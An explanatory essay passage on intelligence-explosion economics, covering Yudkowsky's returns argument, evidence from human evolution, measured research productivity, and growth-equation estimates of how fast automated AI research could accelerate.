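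Yudkowsky had some evidence about which of these is closest to the truth. Intel's investment had grown exponentially, but computing power had doubled faster. Carl Shulman, who had written guest posts in the 2008 debate, observed that Intel does not employ 343 million people, meaning that its workforce had not grown in proportion to computing power. If spending is a fair measure of the work, each doubling took less than twice as much work as the one before, and the series still has a finite sum. But much of the spending went on factories and equipment, and faster thinking would not speed those up as much. Economists have since tried to measure this kind of return by fitting growth equations.

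### The facts a theory has to fit

Yudkowsky thought any theory of returns should be able to explain chip research and a number of other cases. These included several from technology and science, and the evolution of the human brain, which he considered the most important.

| Case | What people put in | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Chess hardware | Exponentially more computing for the same program | Steady gains in playing strength |
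| Chess software | Better algorithms | A program about 500 rating points stronger than Deep Blue, with a fifth of the computing |
| Computer chips | Exponentially more money and research | Computing power that grew faster than the investment |
| The world economy | Exponentially growing investment | Exponentially growing output, which outpaced population |
| Science | Papers whose number doubled about every 27 years | Perhaps no more change from 1970 to 2010 than from 1930 to 1970 |
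| Books in Europe | The printing press | A surge in new books that was faster than exponential |

Whether returns look logarithmic depends on what we count as an equal gain. Measured by rating, chess hardware looks like good evidence for a fizzle, because each equal gain takes twice as much computing as the last. But chess ratings are themselves logarithmic, since a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. If each doubling of computing adds 60 points, the odds of beating a fixed opponent rise by a factor of 1.41 per doubling, so they grow as the square root of computing. A million times as much computing would multiply the odds by about a thousand. Chess ratings also don't measure how much an extra unit of ability would help an AI improve itself.

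In the chess software comparison, Deep Blue ran at 11.8 billion operations per second and had a rating of around 2,700, while a later program, Deep Rybka 3, had a rating of 3,202 on an ordinary processor. A player with a lead that large should win about 95 percent of the points in a match. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Deep Blue did most of its searching on special chess chips, which its speed figure probably leaves out. But it does show that progress can continue despite diminishing returns to hardware if the software improves too.

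Science is the most worrying case for an optimist about returns on cognitive reinvestment. If the number of papers doubles every 27 years, scientists published about 2.8 times as many from 1970 to 2010 as in the previous forty years. Yudkowsky doubted that the later period had seen more real change. He suspected that the cause was mostly social, with the average contribution falling about as fast as the number of researchers grew. He also mentioned the less cynical explanation that later science is harder. The difference matters because an AI might avoid the problems of large human organizations but would still have to do the harder science.

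Yudkowsky concluded from these cases that there is no single law of returns. He thought it was a mistake to pick whichever case seems most like AI and extend its curve, or to count how often each kind of curve appears in history and treat AI's curve as a random draw from that set. Because the cases are all true at once, he took them to describe different parts of one function with several inputs. A model of chess programs, for example, should relate their strength to both computing power and the time programmers have spent on them. It could then predict what happens if the programmers become faster or smarter, which a graph of chess ratings over time cannot do. He thought the Lucas critique required microfoundations of this kind.

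### More minds or better ones?

With a given amount of computing power, one could run more minds, larger minds, faster minds or better-designed ones. Yudkowsky thought the returns probably ranked as follows:

quantity < (size, speed) < quality

He put quantity last because many discoveries have to happen one after another. Nobody could have invented the transistor before someone had discovered electricity. Intel doesn't hire twice as many researchers to produce new chips twice as fast, which suggests to him that most of its future discoveries depend on earlier ones. A fast mind can do the work of several slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible.

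His argument for size was similar. A processor divided into ten parts that communicate poorly can do no better than the original on any problem, and does worse on many. He doubted that ten times as many researchers with brains a fifth the size would be an improvement, even though their total brain size would be twice as large.

Yudkowsky's most vivid example was Garry Kasparov's 1999 internet chess game against a "World Team". More than fifty thousand people took part, and about five thousand voted on a typical move, with advice from several strong young players. The team played far better than its best members could have played alone, but Kasparov won after four months and sixty-two moves. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, and added a note that this substantially weakened the evidence.

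He also pointed out that AIs in the same position could have copied their best player's skill to all the others, which would make a large number of AIs much more useful than a large number of people. This is a good reason to expect a lot from AI, but it also weakens the argument for ranking quantity last, because much of the evidence for that ranking comes from how badly people share what they know.

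The benefit of thinking faster is also limited by how long researchers must wait for equipment. Yudkowsky wrote that astronomers who thought twice as fast might only become twice as frustrated about waiting for telescopes. He thought equipment was not what held back most fields, because most laboratories close at night so that the researchers can sleep. But if a laboratory uses its equipment for eight hours a day, researchers who thought more than three times as fast could keep it busy around the clock and would still have to wait for it. Yudkowsky expected an AI to invest in better equipment at that point, though he accepted that this would take longer than rewriting a program.

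His main evidence on the quality of a mind's design was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. A human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, but no number of chimpanzees could do the work of a human scientist, and he thought most of the difference lay in how the brain works. He added that in any field of computing where programs are visibly improving, a modern program on a ten-year-old computer usually beats a ten-year-old program on a modern computer.

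Yudkowsky used the ranking to argue that Hanson's forecasts were too low, since Hanson had modeled only an increase in the number of minds. After reading a draft, Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a model does not mean the factor is small, and that every model has to leave out something important. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought everything Hanson had left out would make growth faster.

The ranking is plausible as an order of usefulness, but it leaves out how hard each kind of mind is to produce. Another copy of a mind needs only more hardware, while a better design needs a discovery, and nobody knew how much work that would take. If good discoveries are rare enough, most of the growth could still come from copies, as in Hanson's model.

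### Chalmers's thesis and Bostrom's ratio

Chalmers's proportionality thesis is also a claim about *k*. According to the thesis, an increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the machines one can design. Suppose a machine with an ability of 100 can build one with an ability of 110. If "equal" means another 10 percent, the next gains are 11 and 12.1, and *k* is 1.1. If it means another 10 points, every gain is 10 and *k* is 1. The thesis therefore doesn't imply any particular curve without a scale of intelligence. It also leaves out how long each machine takes to build, so even a *k* of 1.1 could mean very slow growth.

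The philosopher Nick Bostrom included time in the formula he proposed in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The effort can come from people or from the AI itself, so the formula covers the period when people still do most of the work.

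If an AI of intelligence *I* supplies all the effort, growth is exponential when recalcitrance stays constant and linear when recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*. If recalcitrance is proportional to 1/*I*, the growth rate is proportional to *I*², as in the calculation with continuously upgraded chips, and *I* reaches infinity in a finite time. Recalcitrance falls in that calculation because every doubling takes the same amount of work, but a doubling from 100 to 200 adds a hundred times as many units of speed as a doubling from 1 to 2.

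Bostrom's formula is useful because it separates effort from difficulty, which he calls recalcitrance. People easily confuse the two when they look at a curve of progress. But nobody can observe recalcitrance directly. If we calculate it by dividing past effort by past progress, the formula is true by definition, and we can't predict anything with it until we say how recalcitrance will change. Yudkowsky's argument about chips has the same gap, since he admitted that the difficulty of designing them is hard to observe.

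### A program in three steps

Yudkowsky proposed to deal with this by writing down many possible curves and checking which ones fit the past. Researchers would first turn each person's view into exact relationships between investment and output, and state which historical facts that person thinks rule out which curves. Someone who expects a fizzle, for instance, would have to explain how chip companies got exponential gains. This step might expose assumptions that people had not noticed they were making, though it would not show who is right.

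The second step would combine these separate models into a common one. The main result would be a large table showing which assumptions lead to which outcomes, and which facts are hard to reconcile with each assumption. Readers could then see, for example, that one theory requires a sudden bend in a curve where another does not.

In the third step, researchers would try to work out what a reasonable person should believe. They would start with a wide range of possible curves, give more weight to the simple and regular ones, and adjust the weights according to how well each curve fits history. The remaining curves would give a probability for each outcome. Researchers would also change parts of the model to see whether the answers changed.

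Yudkowsky proposed this program in the report but did not carry it out. He thought the full program would take at least as much work as a doctoral thesis and might need several researchers, but he expected it to produce only a few rough yes-or-no answers. He did not think it could predict when an intelligence explosion would happen, and he and Shulman were still trying to understand why their own median estimates were forty-five years apart.

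Yudkowsky thought he already knew one of the answers. He expected AI to go foom because he thought history had ruled out most of the regular curves that lead to any other outcome. The third step was supposed to test conclusions of this kind, and in 2013 he based this one mainly on his own reading of how human intelligence evolved.

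## What does human evolution show about returns on intelligence?

Yudkowsky's main evidence that an AI could keep getting good returns from improving itself was the evolution of human intelligence. In 2008 he claimed that natural selection had improved brains at a steady or slightly accelerating pace. In the 2013 report he defended this claim with the fossil record, arguing that if each improvement had been much harder to find than the last, the later ones would have taken much longer.

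Yudkowsky put about 3.2 million years between Australopithecus, an upright-walking relative of ours with a small brain, and *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million years between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. If progress had slowed to a tenth of its earlier rate, the second step would have brought only about an eighteenth as much improvement as the first, which is hard to believe of the step that produced us. If progress had slowed only by half, the second step would have brought a little over a quarter as much improvement, and nobody can measure improvement well enough to rule that out. He relied on signs such as throat shapes, tools, campfires and skull sizes, and judged that progress looked "linear or moderately superlinear".

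### Bigger brains and cheaper lighting

The human brain is four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses roughly 20 percent of the body's energy. Yudkowsky credited most of the difference in ability between the two species to better algorithms. Strong selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so he argued that humans should have appeared much sooner if quadrupling the brain of an Australopithecus had been enough.

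He also thought that better algorithms had made larger brains more worthwhile. An animal can't use the same energy for both its brain and its immune system. Natural selection should roughly balance the two, so that a little extra energy helps the animal reproduce about equally well wherever it goes. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do its usual work with 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20. If more thinking would be of little use, the brain will shrink and the body will use the saved energy elsewhere, but our ancestors' brains grew.

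Yudkowsky compared the growth of our ancestors' brains to a household's spending on light. Suppose the household spends $100 a year on light, and bulbs become twice as efficient. If its rooms are already bright enough, it will get the same light for $50. If it instead starts lighting the garden and spends $150, it is buying three times as much light, so the extra light must be worth more to it than other things it could buy. Economists call this increase in spending the Jevons paradox. Our ancestors likewise devoted more energy to their brains as their brains' algorithms improved, and Yudkowsky inferred that larger brains still brought more thinking, and that more thinking still helped them reproduce.

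However, a household may also buy more light because electricity gets cheaper, or because someone starts reading at night. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has argued that cooking gave our ancestors enough energy for a larger brain. Thinking may also have become more useful as their rivals became cleverer. Neither explanation requires better algorithms. The growth of the brain is good evidence that the benefits of extra brain outweighed the drawbacks, but it doesn't show why.

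Herculano-Houzel also counted the neurons in the brains of many species. Humans have about 86 billion, roughly the number expected for a primate brain of that size. Yudkowsky agreed that a human brain looks much like a scaled-up chimpanzee brain, with a larger prefrontal cortex and many small changes. This may support the idea that adding hardware can improve an AI, but it gives less support to his claim that algorithms accounted for most of the gain in human intelligence.

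He explained the similarity by the order in which genes have to spread. If gene B helps only animals that already have gene A, B can't spread widely until A is common. A few hundred thousand generations therefore allow many small adjustments but not a complicated new organ. This is plausible, and small adjustments could matter a lot, since two computers with the same number of transistors can run very different programs. But we can't judge how good a brain's program was from neuron counts or skulls.

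Human brain size rules out some pessimistic theories, such as one in which our ancestors needed a hundred times as much brain to become human. But the actual fourfold increase is only two doublings, so it is compatible with a theory in which each equal gain in ability takes twice as much brain as the last.

Differences among people don't settle the question either. Brain size correlates with measured IQ at about 0.3, so it accounts for about 9 percent of the variation, and some of that may come from childhood health. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do. Difficult births could have kept heads from growing larger, but Yudkowsky noted that many people with larger-than-average heads were born without harming their mothers. He accepted that the returns on larger brains, or on thinking itself, may have leveled off in recent evolution.

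### Folding in the curve

Yudkowsky folded this curve in on itself, as he had done with Moore's law, so that the mind supplies the effort in place of natural selection. He gave no equation for this case, but a simple one fits his description. Let *P* be all the optimization that has gone into a mind so far, and let its intelligence be *P*^*a*. If *a* is 1, twice as much optimization gives twice as much intelligence. If intelligence then supplies the optimization,

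d*P*/d*t* = *c*·*P*^*a*

where *c* is a constant. Each doubling of *P* takes 2^(1−*a*) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes a year:

| *a* | Second doubling | Eleventh doubling | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 32 years | No limit |
| 0.9 | 12.9 months | 2 years | No limit |
| 1 | 12 months | 1 year | No limit |
| 1.1 | 11.2 months | 6 months | 15 years |
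| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 11 days | 3.4 years |

Growth is exponential when *a* is 1, reaches infinity in a finite time when *a* is larger, and slows down when *a* is smaller. Yudkowsky reads the record as showing "linear or moderately superlinear" returns, which means that *a* is 1 or slightly more. But we can't tell from the fossils whether *a* is above or below 1.

This matters more late in the curve than early on. If the first doubling takes a year, the eleventh, which starts when *P* has grown about a thousandfold, takes two years with an *a* of 0.9 and six months with an *a* of 1.1. That is a large difference, but if the first doubling took only a week, growth would be startlingly fast even with the lower *a*.

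The choice of scale is a bigger problem. The equation assumes that a mind with twice the intelligence does twice as much to improve itself. If it does four times as much, an *a* of 1 leads to a runaway, but if it does only 1.4 times as much, growth slows. We can't learn which is right from skulls and stone tools, because none of our ancestors redesigned their own brains.

### How strong was the selection?

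The calculation also treats time as a measure of effort, but selection for intelligence may have become stronger. The more our ancestors did with their brains, the more their success depended on intelligence. Suppose the two steps from Australopithecus to *Homo sapiens* brought equal improvements. If selection on brains was about 1.8 times as strong during the second step, both steps took the same amount of optimization, and returns were merely constant. If selection was stronger than that, returns diminished.

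Yudkowsky thought selection on brains had probably intensified greatly. He was surprised by a 2007 claim that human genetic change had sped up a hundredfold since the start of farming, though he thought much of that change might involve traits such as the ability to digest milk and wheat. Even so, he argued that the benefit of each new mutation can't have fallen very far, because natural selection is bad at spreading mutations that help only a little.

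A mutation with a reproductive advantage of *s* has about a 2*s* chance of spreading through the whole population. In a population of *N*, this takes about 2·ln(*N*)/*s* generations. Among half a million individuals, a mutation with a 3 percent advantage has a 6 percent chance of spreading and needs about 875 generations to do so. Reducing the advantage to 0.3 percent lowers the chance to 0.6 percent and raises the time to about 8,750 generations. If the advantages had kept shrinking like this, the evolution of intelligence would have nearly stopped.

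The argument limits how small the advantages could become, but not how rare useful mutations could be. Those advantages are also measured in offspring rather than ability. Yudkowsky acknowledged that a tiny difference in intelligence could bring a large reproductive advantage if everyone wanted the cleverest mate. An AI working on a hard scientific problem does not gain a similar advantage from being slightly better.

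### Was culture a one-time gain?

Hanson and Yudkowsky both counted the rise of humans over chimpanzees as a real takeover, but they explained it differently. Yudkowsky gave most of the credit to better brains, while Hanson gave it to language and the culture it let people accumulate. Researchers who study other animals have the same disagreement. Stout and Hecht (2017) use "individual cognition" for accounts in which people have more complex cultures mainly because each person evolved to be more intelligent. They add that no other species comes close to human culture, and that researchers dispute whether any other species accumulates culture at all.

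If Hanson is right, the moon landing is weaker evidence of the power of a single brain than it seems, because it required many people who could build on what earlier generations had learned. A species can start accumulating knowledge only once, so an AI that already has human knowledge could not repeat the gain from starting by getting a better brain.

Yudkowsky replied that culture and intelligence depend on each other. He thought chimpanzees probably wouldn't understand linear algebra in a million years, even if they could transfer their skills directly from brain to brain. He also doubted that people are near the limit of sharing what they know, since they can't copy skills directly as AIs might.

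But the first bit of sharing may be the most valuable. Yudkowsky considered a case in which a civilization's success depends on the largest pool of thinking that anyone can build on. If a hundred million individuals share nothing, each can use only their own thinking. If a thousand individuals share 1 percent of their thinking, the pool is worth ten individuals' thinking. A hundred million who share 1 percent have a pool worth a million, while a thousand who share everything have a pool worth a thousand. By this count, a project would need a million perfectly sharing AIs to match a hundred million people who share 1 percent. It might be able to run that many with enough hardware, but the leap would then come from numbers as well as from better sharing.

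The printing press is a better reason to doubt that the gains from culture came all at once. People had been talking and writing for thousands of years, yet a cheaper way to share writing still seems to have brought very large returns. AIs wouldn't necessarily get equally large returns from sharing skills, but nothing in the history of culture suggests that people had exhausted the possible gains from it.

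Yudkowsky was less impressed by the idea that humans have crossed a final threshold of generality, after which a mind can think about anything. With unlimited time and paper, a person could carry out by hand a program that simulates John von Neumann and still not understand what the simulated von Neumann was thinking. So a mind that can follow any program may still be unable to understand some subjects. An AI that could give itself new ways to represent a problem might understand subjects that people can't.

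In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope gives a different reason not to expect a second leap. Evolution slowly adjusts how brains learn, but each animal must learn almost everything from scratch, and what it learned is lost when it dies. Culture removed much of that waste by passing knowledge between generations. AI developers don't discard everything a system has learned each time they make a small change to how it learns, so they don't have the same waste to remove. This weakens the case for a sudden jump like ours, though it leaves open how much a better-designed mind could gain.

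Culture and brains are also hard to separate as causes. In Scientific American, a researcher who studied orangutans in Sumatra argues that culture promotes intelligence, and that the intelligent animals are mostly the ones that learn from each other. If so, culture may have made larger brains worth the energy they use. Part of what Yudkowsky credited to better algorithms would then have come from having more to learn.

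### Christiano's objection

Yudkowsky thought that if returns to natural selection had diminished, other species should have nearly caught up with us in intelligence. Many species are poisonous, for comparison, but none has far better poison than all the others. Our lead is weaker evidence against diminishing returns than it seems, because Neanderthals were close competitors until our species replaced them, and chimpanzees would have caught up only if selection had been pushing them in the same direction.

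Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that natural selection did not favor chimpanzees for designing technology or accumulating culture, so a few simple changes might have made them much better at both. Even among humans, passing on knowledge helps the group far more than it helps the person who does it. The abilities that let humans take over may have improved quickly because selection for them began late. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful all along, so Christiano expected their progress to be smoother.

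Yudkowsky answered that natural selection still turned something like a chimpanzee into a human with fairly few genetic changes, so such changes must exist, whatever selection was favoring at the time. If selection for technological ability began late, producing that ability took even less optimization, which suggests very good returns. But the returns may have been good only because easy improvements had piled up unused, and developers who had been looking for such improvements from the start would find fewer left.

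The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He considered three explanations for why other animals lack advanced culture, and roughly estimated how likely each was to be the most important. He gave 45 percent to Christiano's explanation, that selection doesn't directly favor advanced culture, and 15 percent to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex for other animals to evolve. The third explanation was that language needs a listener as well as a speaker, and the listener has to be able to trust what it hears.

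The remaining 40 percent went to the possibility that culture isn't very useful until an animal is already good at other things. If each animal has a 90 percent chance of copying a skill correctly, the first mistake comes after about ten copies on average. At 95 percent, it comes after about twenty, so a small improvement in copying can make a skill last twice as long. A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* objected that some skills are easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a species can pass on might still rise gradually.

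Ngo also doubted that developers would always notice simple improvements. He cited how AI researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*. A commenter named Rohin answered that selecting for the right thing matters more than selecting cleverly. A student who learns physics may later pick up abstract algebra very quickly, but that is because they had not been trying to learn algebra before. This is a good defense of Christiano if developers can recognize and measure the abilities that will matter most, but Ngo thought they might not be able to.

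### Planets without observers

Intelligence could also look easier to evolve than it is, because we can only observe from a planet where it evolved. Perhaps intelligence almost never evolves, but any observers would still live on a planet where it did. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom studied this problem in 2012, and Yudkowsky used a result that Hanson published in 1998.

Suppose many people have two hours to open two locks. The first takes anywhere from 0 to 200 hours, and the second takes anywhere from 0 to 20. Hardly anyone will open both in time, but those who do will have spent equally long on each lock on average, even though the first is ten times as hard. We therefore can't infer how hard a lock is from how long it took only the people who succeeded.

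By the same reasoning, very unlikely steps in evolution should be spread across Earth's history. If there were five of them in four billion years, a particular one had about a 0.6 percent chance of taking less than 5 million years and about a 6 percent chance of taking less than 50 million. The path from Australopithecus to us was therefore probably too short to include such a step, and even the path from mouse-like ancestors was fairly short. The origin of life and the first multicellular organisms are better candidates.

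This removes the worry about an almost impossible step near the end, but it doesn't show that 5 million years was typical. A step that usually takes 20 million years will sometimes take 5 million, and we have only one example.

Yudkowsky expected the same path to be easier for engineers than for natural selection, because people can plan several changes together. Animals almost never evolve a freely turning wheel, since half a wheel is of little use, but an engineer can imagine the whole wheel before building it. He would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and then another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*. The two species share most of their brain structures, so most of the work should already be done.

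This is convincing if the engineers build something like an *erectus* brain. They might instead get similar performance another way, as chess programs did, and find that it doesn't extend to the things only people can do. Yudkowsky thought this possible but unlikely. In that case, the short time between *Homo erectus* and us would be little guide to how much work the engineers had left.

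## What returns to research have been measured since?

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky asked how much harder each improvement is to find than the last, but he included few measurements. Economists have since measured this in ordinary industries. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth each researcher brings about. If ten researchers used to raise output by 2 percent a year and it now takes twenty, research productivity has halved, even though growth is unchanged.

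### Eighteen times as many researchers

The study's best-known example is computer chips, where doubling the density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which reported on an earlier version of the study, put the fall in research productivity at about 6.8 percent a year, a rate that halves it roughly every ten years.

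In the economy as a whole, too, the number of researchers has grown several times over while productivity growth has fluctuated only slightly, according to the blog Conversable Economist (2020). Bloom and colleagues conclude that exponential growth continues because large increases in research effort make up for falling research productivity. This supports Hanson's expectation that people find the easy ideas first.

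Chip density grew far more than the number of researchers, which rose 18-fold. Density that doubles every two years doubles twenty times in forty years, an increase of about a millionfold. An 18-fold increase in researchers is a little over four doublings. Each doubling of density therefore took about 15 percent more research than the one before.

Yudkowsky's calculation about engineers who run on their own chips needed a number like this. If speed doubles along with density, each doubling would take about 58 percent as long as the last, and his infinite series would add up to about 42 months instead of 36. The true figure is probably less favorable. As Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho explain in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Bloom and colleagues counted researchers by dividing research spending by wages. Their count therefore includes spending on equipment, which faster thinking can't replace.

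### When research produces more researchers

Falling research productivity doesn't rule out an explosion, because an AI company's research can increase the number of its researchers. Suppose a company runs 1,000 automated researchers, who take a year to make its software twice as efficient. The company can then run 2,000 on the same computers. If the next doubling takes 1,500 researcher-years, research productivity has fallen by a third, but the 2,000 researchers finish in nine months. As with Yudkowsky's chip engineers, progress keeps speeding up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

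Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe this with an equation that economists use for innovation. The paper has 22 authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Their equation is

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*β*)·*E*^*λ*

where:

- *A* is the quality of AI software, such as how much it can do with a given amount of computing power.
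- *t* is time, so d*A*/d*t* is how fast the software is improving.
- *E* is effective research labor, whether people or AIs supply it.
- *λ* (lambda) is the return on having more researchers at the same time. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 41 percent faster, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work.
- *β* (beta) measures how much harder improvements become as software gets better. If *β* is 1, the same researchers produce half the percentage growth once the software is twice as good.

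Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *A*^(−*β*)·*E*^*λ*. If people do the research, *E* depends on how many people companies hire. If software does all of it on a fixed number of computers, software that is twice as efficient supplies twice as many researchers. Then *E* is proportional to *A*, and

growth rate = *c*·*A*^(*λ*−*β*)

where *c* is a constant. This is Yudkowsky's folding in, with research in place of evolution. The feedback exponent, *λ* − *β*, decides the outcome. If it is positive, growth speeds up as the software improves. If it is zero, growth stays exponential, and if it is negative, growth slows.

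### Ten times faster in seventeen months

Chan and colleagues use a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01, so the feedback exponent is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly better software reduces the computing needed to train an AI. Growth becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings. They round this up to nine, which take about 17 months:

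4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17

By then, AI would make as much progress in about five weeks as it now makes in a year. The table compares this with the results for exponents of zero and −0.39.

| Feedback exponent | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Ninth doubling | All nine doublings | Growth rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 3.4 months | 1.5 months | 16 days | 17 months | 11 times as fast |
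| 0 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 years | Unchanged |
| −0.39 | 5.9 months | 13 months | 3.3 years | 12.6 years | One-eleventh as fast |

The software ends up about 500 times better in every row, so even a negative exponent would allow a lot of progress, though it would come more and more slowly.

The 17-month figure depends on how long the first doubling takes. With the eight-month doubling time that Ho and colleagues found for earlier years, it would be about two and a half years. The positive exponent also makes software quality infinite after 19 months, so the equation must fail before then.

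Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day. In one set of tests, AIs used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run about 20 million automated researchers on the first day that AIs reach expert level, if those AIs need no more computing power than today's systems. Leading companies employ only thousands of human researchers.

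If the switch to automated research multiplied the workforce by only a thousand, a *λ* of 1.40 would immediately make progress about 16,000 times faster, and the first doubling would take about 12 minutes instead of 4.5 months. That result is absurd, which is a good reason not to trust this *λ* for very large workforces. The 17-month example avoids the problem by starting from today's pace.

### Where the estimates come from

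The values of 1.40 and 1.01 are averages across three areas of AI, namely computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (in which an AI learns by trial and error). They come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which Ho and Whitfill (2025) wrote for Epoch AI, an organization that researches trends in AI. Ho and Whitfill used the number of papers published in each area to represent research effort, and compared the growth in that number with estimates of how quickly the software had improved.

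Their main result is a ratio, *r* = *λ*/*β*, called the returns to research effort. When *β* is positive, *r* is above 1 exactly when the feedback exponent is positive. Erdil and colleagues show how to estimate it from two growth rates. If research effort and software both grow steadily, the expression *A*^(−*β*)·*E*^*λ* has to stay constant. That requires *β* times the growth rate of software to equal *λ* times the growth rate of effort, so

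*r* = growth rate of software / growth rate of research effort

If software improves by 30 percent a year while research effort grows by 20 percent, *r* is about 1.5. By the same method, *r* is about 5 for chips, because density doubled about five times each time the number of researchers doubled.

For AI, the central estimates of *r* run from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues report a 90 percent interval of 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, entirely above 1. The intervals for the other two areas, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values below and above 1, so an explosion and a fizzle are both possible.

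These estimates are better evidence about whether growth would speed up than about how quickly. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress for each area, which is not enough to estimate *λ* and *β* separately and reliably. They regard a *λ* above 1 as unrealistic, because it would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Erdil and colleagues cite a review that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers in other kinds of research.

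The ratio of 1.40 to 1.01 is about 1.39. If we keep this ratio but lower *λ* to 1, the feedback exponent falls to 0.28, and growth takes about 23 months to become ten times faster. If *λ* is 0.5, the exponent is 0.14, and the same speed-up takes about 44 months. So even if *r* is right, the speed-up would probably take longer than 17 months.

Counts of research effort are also doubtful. Ho and Whitfill point out that the shortcut connections in transformers came from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the work that improved language models. A count of papers from every neighboring field would include many that made no difference. Erdil and colleagues note that effort in a new field usually grows much faster by a narrow count than by a broad one, because the narrow count starts from almost nothing. A narrow count therefore gives a lower *r* from the same record of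 progress.

Bloom and colleagues also ran into this problem. They wanted to study the price of light but gave up because they did not know how to combine research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs into one series.

Chess programs provide better data on progress. The free program Stockfish was updated frequently between 2013 and 2024, and Erdil and colleagues used measurements of how much less computing power each version needed to play equally well. These gains were mostly gradual, with one large jump in 2020, when the developers introduced neural networks. The researchers therefore fit models that allow for both random ups and downs and sudden jumps. But for many kinds of technology, they found that no measure of research effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that *λ* is zero, meaning that effort makes no difference. Since research clearly does make a difference,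 we can learn little about the size of *λ* from such data.

Another weakness of the estimates for AI is that they come from years when computing power was growing very quickly. The transformer's advantage over earlier networks grew as companies trained larger models. A researcher who attributes that whole gain to better software will overestimate *r* for a company that can't get more computers. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and including them would raise *r*.

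### A limit on each round

In 2025 the research group Forethought published several reports on what would happen if AI automated its own research. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded from similar evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns and greatly speed up progress. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how far such an acceleration might go by running a simulation many times, drawing the uncertain numbers at random from wide ranges. They assumed that software could become between a million and 10 million billion times as efficient before reaching its limits, which would be 6 to 16 years of improvement at the recent pace of progress in AI training.

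A limit of this kind stops the growth equation from reaching infinity, but the path up to the limit is still strange. With a feedback exponent of 0.39, software becomes about 500 times better in 17 months and then reaches a millionfold improvement in only about seven more weeks, even though a single large training run can currently take three months or more.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calls the time an AI needs to go once around the feedback loop its generation time. This is the length of a round in Fermi's pile or Yudkowsky's three cases. The growth equation treats improvements as continuous, so every tiny gain immediately helps produce the next one. Ord shows that if rounds can't get shorter than some fixed length, the AI completes only a finite number of them in any finite period and can't reach infinity in that time, however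 large the gain in each round.

Suppose the AI from the 17-month example can put its improvements to use only every three months. Its first round makes the software 55 percent better, as in the continuous version, and the percentage gain per round then grows in proportion to *A*^0.39. After 18 months the software is about 60 times better, compared with about 1,900 times in the continuous version. After two years it is 1,300 times better, by which time the continuous version has gone to infinity. Fixed rounds prevent the infinity, but they delay a thousandfold improvement by only about half a year.

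Ord expects generation times to fall as AI takes over more of the work, and then reach a minimum. Some loops take seconds, such as an AI rewriting its own instructions, but he thinks these would soon stop producing improvements unless the AI itself also got better, which takes longer. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate at first, settle into a fast exponential as generations stop getting shorter, and finally level off. This is the version of an explosion closest to Hanson's picture of a jump from one steady growth rate to another.

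Ord also shows that nobody can tell from an AI's returns over a limited period whether its growth will eventually explode. An *r* estimated from the past decade reflects that decade's conditions, and using it in the equation means assuming that they continue.

### Can clever software replace computers?

The most important objection to these forecasts is that AI researchers need computers for their experiments. They usually have to train a model with a new training method to find out whether the method works. A million automated researchers sharing the same computers might have no way to test most of their ideas.

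Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a formula for total research effort:

*F* = (½·*L*^*ρ* + ½·*K*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

Here *L* is research labor, *K* is computing power for experiments, and both start at 1. The halves give them equal weight, though other weights are possible. The number *ρ* (rho) measures how easily labor can replace computing power. If *ρ* is 1, the two are perfect substitutes. As *ρ* falls below zero, they become complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other.

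| *ρ* | Research effort with ten times the labor | Research effort with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 times | No limit |
| 0 | 3.2 times | No limit |
| −0.2 | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| −1 | 1.8 times | 2 times |

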